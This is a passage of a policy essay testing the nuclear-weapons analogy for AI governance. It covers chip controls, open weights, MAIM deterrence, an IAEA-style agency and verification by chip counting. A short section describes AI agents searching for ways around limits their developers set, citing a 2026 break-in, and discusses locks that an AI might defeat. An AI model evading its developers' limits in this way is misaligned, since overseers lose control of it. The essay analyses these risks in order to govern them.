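A rule on military decisions would come closest to a real limit, since it would restrict how armed forces use AI. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, let alone whether the officer had time to think or simply pressed a button every few seconds. The rule could still influence behaviour if both armed forces wrote it into their orders and training, because officers generally follow orders even without foreign monitoring. There is no public sign so far that either has done so as a result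 of the Shenzhen meeting.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that governments might find it easier to cooperate where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear questions. Both countries agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and neither gives up a commercial advantage by doing so. That statement is also unverified, but it names a specific decision, which most of the language from Shenzhen does not.

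The missing work is mostly ordinary administration. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, approval from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The steps taken in 2026 therefore resemble the hotline in purpose but not yet in substance, and the test ban only in the words officials use. A written definition of a reportable incident and a pair of offices that exchanged test messages would bring the channel up to the standard of the 1963 hotline. Washington and Beijing could do both without trusting each other or slowing their laboratories.

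## Where the analogy fails and what its defenders reply

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that people compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with any of at least fifty alternatives, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Advocates of both racing and restraint use the analogy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before anyone else, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Those who want restraint point instead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

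### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is not a weapon of mass destruction, or a weapon at all. Armed forces use it, but mostly for jobs such as maintenance and planning, and most other uses are commercial. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, but reply that more physicists also help a country do this, and that governments do not regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons. That comparison is weak, because a university takes years to train one physicist, who may refuse to help, whereas a model can assist thousands of people at once.

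Klyman and Piliero (2024) object more precisely, in *AI and the A-bomb*, that AI has no line dividing its peaceful uses from its dangerous ones. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but a country can run power reactors without taking the steps that lead to a bomb. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep those steps out of their programmes. An AI system that helps chemists find new drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

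The claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose makes the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound clearer than it is. France recycles plutonium from used fuel in its power stations, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments had to draw the line through agreements and inspections, though they could rely on physical differences such as the level of enrichment.

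Defenders of the comparison can narrow it to particular capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software. According to Hatz, a study of the 1987 missile treaty (Hickey, 2024) concludes that negotiators must be able to distinguish what they restrict from what they allow. Anthropic tried to draw such a line inside one product by redirecting questions about hacking to a weaker model. But it could do so only because it held the weights, so that line is much easier to remove than the difference between uranium enriched to 5 percent and to 90 percent.

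### Chips are not fissile material

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the problem with treating chips like uranium. Physics largely determines how much plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can set an alarm threshold. Nobody can set a comparable threshold for chips, because the danger of a model also depends on its data, design and training.

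Suppose better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). A model that takes 90,000 chips today would take 30,000 in one year, 10,000 in two and about 3,300 in three. A rule that covered only projects with more than 50,000 chips would fail to cover that model within a year. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but they could not keep cutting the amount like this.

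Horowitz and Kahn ask whether those who hold an input can keep others from getting it. Chips come closest to passing this test. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken restricted chips into China, and the restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. In Horowitz and Kahn's view, export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

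The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. By contrast, a country with only a seventh of the material needed for a nuclear bomb cannot build one.

But chips also limit how much a country can do with a model it already has. If two countries have equally good models and equally efficient chips, the one with seven times as many chips can run seven times as many copies. Chip controls may therefore do more to limit the scale of a rival's AI than to keep the rival from having advanced AI. Limiting scale is still useful, but non-proliferation aims to keep a country from getting even one bomb. Limiting scale also does little to stop a small group that wants to run a single dangerous model.

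### What happens after a release

Defenders of the analogy have the weakest answer to the objection that AI models can be copied. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. A government that wants to help another build a bomb has to move reactors, centrifuges or scientists, and Klyman and Piliero point out that such transfers are fairly easy to notice. After a developer releases a model's weights, there is no shipment to intercept, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

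The comparison has some value before an AI system is released, because knowledge of the bomb spread too. Panda notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood that there was no single secret to protect. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2022 study of the wartime projects, took Soviet spying as a warning. Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, ideas would leak quickly enough to keep rivals close behind, so a laboratory should not postpone safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system.

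If anything, the nuclear comparison understates the damage a leak of AI model weights can do, because the thief gets the finished product, not just the designs. Once weights are public, governments have to focus on protecting what the model could attack, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

### A deterrent that levels off

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of nuclear weapons is mostly binary, because even a few crude bombs transform a country's position. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which aimed to stop Iran from getting a first bomb. AI's value rises gradually with its performance, as an engine's does. Klyman and Piliero include a similar point in their list of differences, that the advantages from AI don't level off as those from nuclear weapons do.

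AI's value grows gradually as it improves, which makes a limit on AI harder to accept than a limit on missiles. A government with enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from another hundred, but one that stops improving its AI may give up new medicines, industrial growth and better cyber defences. Gradual growth in value also makes small leads less frightening, because a rival with a slightly better model has nothing like the advantage that the only country with a bomb would have.

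The nuclear record weakens the contrast somewhat. The superpowers kept building warheads long after extra ones had stopped adding much to deterrence. Those diminishing returns made limits possible, but it took domestic politics, cost and changes of leadership to bring them about.

Horowitz and Kahn also make an exception for superintelligence, which could in theory give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many people who compare AI with the bomb have this possibility in mind, so much of the dispute is about what AI will become, and nuclear history cannot settle that question.

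### Company executives and sole authority

Governments have controlled every nuclear weapons programme, but companies dominate AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in February 2026 and reports that several thought talk of a new Manhattan Project obscured the dominance of companies. The American government tried to control the bomb through central secrecy, but it cannot control AI that way because it is not the main builder.

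The money also comes from different sources. The Federation puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and capital investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Private investors supply much of the AI money because they expect to sell AI widely. A government could fund a secret AI project, but it would still be competing with companies that had strong reasons to sell similar models.

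Gibbons nevertheless finds one useful similarity. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, from anywhere in the world. The head of a leading AI company can also decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans dislike the president's power, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it for a first strike. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

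The comparison is a fair warning about concentrated power, but launching nuclear weapons and releasing a model differ in ways that matter for reform. American planners gave the launch decision to one person partly because missiles could arrive in half an hour. No company has to release a model that quickly, so requiring approval from a board or an outside reviewer would be much less risky than requiring it for a launch. A release also does its harm indirectly, through what users do with the model, and a company that keeps the weights can withdraw it. An executive's authority isn't final either. In June 2026 the American government took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release.

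That episode also counts against the view that private ownership puts AI beyond government control. Civilian reactors had private owners too, and the US government licensed them before the IAEA existed. LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a related lesson from nuclear history in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. This is sensible advice for the United States and China, since neither can promise another government anything about companies it does not control.

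### Limits without a Hiroshima

AI has not caused mass deaths. Several scholars Hatz reviews think this is why governments disagree about its risks, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did. Panda suggests that AI may never have a moment like Hiroshima. It may improve step by step and spread as electricity and aviation did, with its effects on war and politics appearing over many years.

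Even a sudden breakthrough in AI might be hard to recognise, because it would leave no debris like the radioactive material that American aircraft collected after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even with that debris, analysts disagreed about whether it came from a bomb, and Panda adds that President Truman seems to have gone on doubting that the Soviet Union had one.

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI's dangers with nuclear winter, the long worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

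However, Hiroshima had less effect than this objection implies. According to Hatz's summary of a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, the bomb briefly made extreme ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, senior officials seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. None of those plans succeeded. The first treaty to limit testing came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came five years later.

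The test ban is more encouraging for people who want limits on AI before a disaster, because much of the public pressure for it came from concern about fallout, a slow and widespread harm. But chemists could measure fallout in children's baby teeth, and critics of AI still have no comparable way to measure its harms.

### When AI acts against its makers' wishes

Nuclear accidents and near misses came from human error, faulty equipment and misunderstandings. AI adds a risk that warheads never posed, because AI agents can search for a way around the limits their developers set, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. The danger could grow if companies let AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

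Klyman and Piliero recommend borrowing a nuclear safety measure called the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a warhead. They write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that even rivals would use. But Hatz cites a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing complicated safety technology requires considerable trust because engineers from both sides have to work closely together and may expose secrets.

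An AI lock would also be harder to make secure. A coded lock on a warhead only has to stop people, but a lock on a capable AI system may have to stop the system itself, which could be better than its designers at finding flaws in software.

Panda replies that machines were seldom the whole problem in the nuclear age either. In the Cuban missile crisis, most of the danger came from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. AI companies can rush tests and ignore warnings for the same reasons, so they need sound organisations as well as models that follow instructions. That lesson applies well to AI, but it covers only part of the risk, because a careful organisation can still lose control of a system it does not understand.

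A working bomb threatened the country that owned it far less than it threatened that country's enemies, whereas an uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone. This difference could make cooperation easier in one respect, because rivals would share an interest in preventing that harm. But a government that is confident of keeping control will think mainly about what it could gain.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

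The most direct adaptation of nuclear strategy to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, because success might let the rival disarm or dominate everyone else. If every country expects sabotage, none has much reason to try.

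A government carrying out the threatened sabotage might first corrupt a training run through a secret cyberattack, then attack more openly, and finally destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI without human researchers.

The name copies mutual assured destruction, but the logic is different. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. It works if

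*p* × *L* > *V*

where *p* is the chance of retaliation, *L* the attacker's loss and *V* what the attacker would gain. Because *L* is so large, *p* can be small. If the gain is worth 1,000 and losing its cities would cost the attacker 20,000, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent makes the attack a losing bet.

MAIM mostly threatens to make the project fail. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops it in time, *K* the money still needed to finish it and *D* any further damage the saboteur does. A government that cares only about its expected gain gives up if

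*q* × (*V* + *D*) > *V* − *K*

With the prize again worth 1,000, a remaining cost of 50 and no further damage, *q* has to exceed 95 percent. Further damage of 450 lowers that threshold to about 66 percent. If the government also thinks it has an even chance of losing control of the AI and gaining nothing, the prize is worth only 500 to it, and the threshold falls to about 47 percent. These values are invented, but they show that sabotage usually has to be much more reliable than retaliation, and that MAIM works best against governments that fear superintelligence.

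| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What it must find out | Who attacked | What the rival is building and how close it is |
| What the other side loses | Its cities | Its project, and perhaps its data centres |
| Effect of better protection | Hidden missiles make deterrence steadier | Well-defended data centres make it weaker |

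Critics have focused on these differences. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks clear red lines, good visibility and a dependable way to retaliate. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the description of the rivalry but doubts that governments could monitor the red lines or that sabotage would stop a rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, add that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the formula, *K* and *D* are then both close to zero, so the threat of sabotage is enough only if sabotage is certain.

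AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that governments could not see each other's progress well enough. Suppose 10 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence, and spies identify 9 of them but also wrongly suspect 18 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the projects they flag would then be false alarms. A government with hidden missiles can wait for better information after a warning, because it can retaliate later. Under MAIM, waiting may mean acting too late, so a government has a reason to attack on weak evidence.

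Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM as if it were nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage needs no second-strike force and can discourage a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. They also consider precise red lines unnecessary, since American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons are deliberately vague and seem to work. In their view, a race to superintelligence would tempt governments to attack even without MAIM, and MAIM would at least add warnings, inspections and agreed steps of escalation.

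Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not need every condition of nuclear deterrence. But the Iranian example is not reassuring, because sabotage delayed Iran's programme for years without persuading its government to give up enrichment, and the dispute still led to air strikes. The red line is also less clear than they suggest, because developers already use AI in their research and might hand over the remaining human tasks one at a time. It is also unclear how long rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years.

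MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, the threat would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. But a laboratory open to Chinese or American saboteurs may also be open to criminals trying to steal its models. Companies would find it difficult to improve their security against thieves without also improving it much against foreign governments.

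*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents such a standoff as possible, but with great uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be. MAIM is more convincing as a description of how frightened governments might behave than as a plan for keeping them safe. Its best parts, the inspections and the talks about thresholds, would be useful even without the threats. However, Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that governments will not accept inspections unless they fear something worse.

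### An atomic agency for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have suggested an international AI body similar to the IAEA. It could set safety standards, do research, inspect developers and spread the benefits of AI.

Many of the studies in Hatz's review doubt that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. AI changes faster than international bodies usually do, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules. Horowitz and Kahn compare the nuclear system to an export cartel, whose members offer peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept the rules and withhold it from others. A cartel needs something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and each release of an open-weight model weakens that advantage.

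A more basic problem is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises open only the civilian sites they choose. If AI inspections followed the same rules exactly, they would cover most of the world closely but largely exempt the United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification that AI researchers often fail to separate. The IAEA checks whether material inside a country is going to peaceful uses, while arms control inspectors check whether rival powers are keeping limits they have agreed with each other. A deal between Washington and Beijing would need the second kind, so the missile treaties are a better model for it than the IAEA.

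The agency also depends on the NPT's bargain, which offers peaceful technology to countries that give up the bomb. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the AI proposals in Hatz's review, describes a similar bargain. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Hatz also cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argued in a 2025 study that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. American and Chinese leaders have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

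The specialists who met in February 2026 did not expect governments to copy the nuclear system and preferred smaller agreements on testing, terms and the most dangerous uses. Some of the IAEA's work, particularly setting standards and training inspectors, could still carry over to AI because it does not depend on a scarce material. The nuclear model is itself in trouble, and Perry World House considers a return to the superpower era's treaties unlikely now that there are three major nuclear rivals.

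### Counting chips and checking what they do

A system for counting chips might work as follows. The few factories that make advanced chips would record each one's serial number and buyer. Owners would report where their chips were, and inspectors would visit data centres to check a random sample. If 1 percent of the chips on an owner's list were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

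1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Counting chips is in one way easier than counting plutonium. At a large plutonium plant, a loss of 0.1 percent can be enough for a bomb. But if a frontier model takes 100,000 chips three months to train, someone who diverted 1 percent of those chips would need 25 years to train the same model. Inspectors could therefore lose track of many chips and still detect a rival frontier project.

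Other differences make chips harder to control than nuclear material. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store is harder to detect. Owners already hold very large numbers of chips that no inspector has recorded. And 1,000 missing chips are too few to train a frontier model quickly but enough to run many copies of a stolen or open-weight one.

Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. The nuclear inspectors had a simpler task. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI agreement, by contrast, might allow some calculations on a rack of computers and forbid others on the same rack.

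Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a possible solution from cryptography. One government runs an agreed program on its private records and gives the other only the result, with proof that the program ran correctly. The first government could show, for instance, that no training run had exceeded a limit, without revealing anything about the models. This protects secrets better than a human inspector can. But the proof covers only the records the first government supplies, which would leave out a hidden data centre, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips.

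Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about such methods. Hatz reports the conclusion that checking AI agreements could become no harder than nuclear verification, provided governments focus on chips and develop the techniques in advance. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches but expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Data centres are easier to check because they stay in one place and need a large power supply, but an army will not readily let foreigners examine the software in its drones.

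Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technical limits have. The test ban talks support this view, since Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see even when inspection would have worked. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the 1963 deadlock in those talks as a warning for AI negotiators. Panda and McKeon advise researchers to prepare verification methods before leaders want an agreement, as scientists did in 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Washington and Beijing could test chip-counting methods on an ordinary commercial data centre without agreeing to any limits.

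### Hatz's defence of the analogy

Hatz argues that researchers can learn from comparing AI with nuclear technology, without denying that the two are very different. The argument draws on how 43 earlier works used the comparison.

To find them, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up the works they cited. Each work had to focus on AI's risks or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear case. Hatz left out works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

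The review sorts the works by the problem they address:

| Problem | Nuclear material that researchers use | An example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Wartime secrecy and the Baruch Plan | Rivals will reject a plan that preserves one country's lead |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence and technology races | Safety work can lead governments to use a risky system sooner |
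| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Checking chips may be easier than checking software |
| Safety rules within a country | Reactor licensing and liability law | Developers should show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed |

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful in three ways, even without close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence. It provides warnings about what failed or would not work for AI. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activity.

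The defence is convincing when the analogy is used to supply concepts. The idea of a second-strike force, for example, helps explain MAIM by showing what it lacks. The defence is less convincing when the analogy is used as a warning, because a warning depends on an important similarity between the two cases. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to expect trouble with a similar AI plan only if the same cause is present, namely a leading side that wants checks first and a rival that wants to catch up first.

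The history of the bomb makes it easier to propose bold policies for AI, but it doesn't favour careful proposals over reckless ones. It can be used to argue for international control or for a new Manhattan Project, which the commission that advised Congress proposed. Horowitz and Kahn add that work on an AI version of the IAEA takes time away from more practical rules.

Hatz's choice of studies also limits the conclusion. A review of works that set out to learn from nuclear history can show how researchers use it, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or medicine. Few works that reject the comparison outright would have qualified for the review. Hatz does note some weaknesses of the method itself, including that there is only one nuclear history and no way to know how it would have gone under other policies.

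### Electricity, cyber weapons and other comparisons

Each of the main rival analogies explains something that the nuclear one misses, but has gaps of its own.

| Comparison | What it explains well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wide use, and slow changes in how people work | Electricity cannot plan an attack or resist its owner |
| Cyber weapons | Easy copying, and difficulty in identifying attackers | Most of AI's uses have nothing to do with attack |
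| Biological research | Useful knowledge that can also cause mass harm | A model's developers can copy and sell it worldwide within hours |
| Aviation and medicines | Testing before sale, and learning from accidents | Models change much faster and have far more uses |

Klyman and Piliero prefer precedents that limit behaviour rather than technology. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks, although both kept the ability to do so. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves, and its warnings could be a model for notices of AI incidents or large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

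These agreements suit a technology that nobody can lock away, but they are easier to break unnoticed. Within about three years of the 2015 promise, American officials accused China of breaking it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The sea agreement has lasted better, partly because each navy can see for itself when the other's ships come too close.
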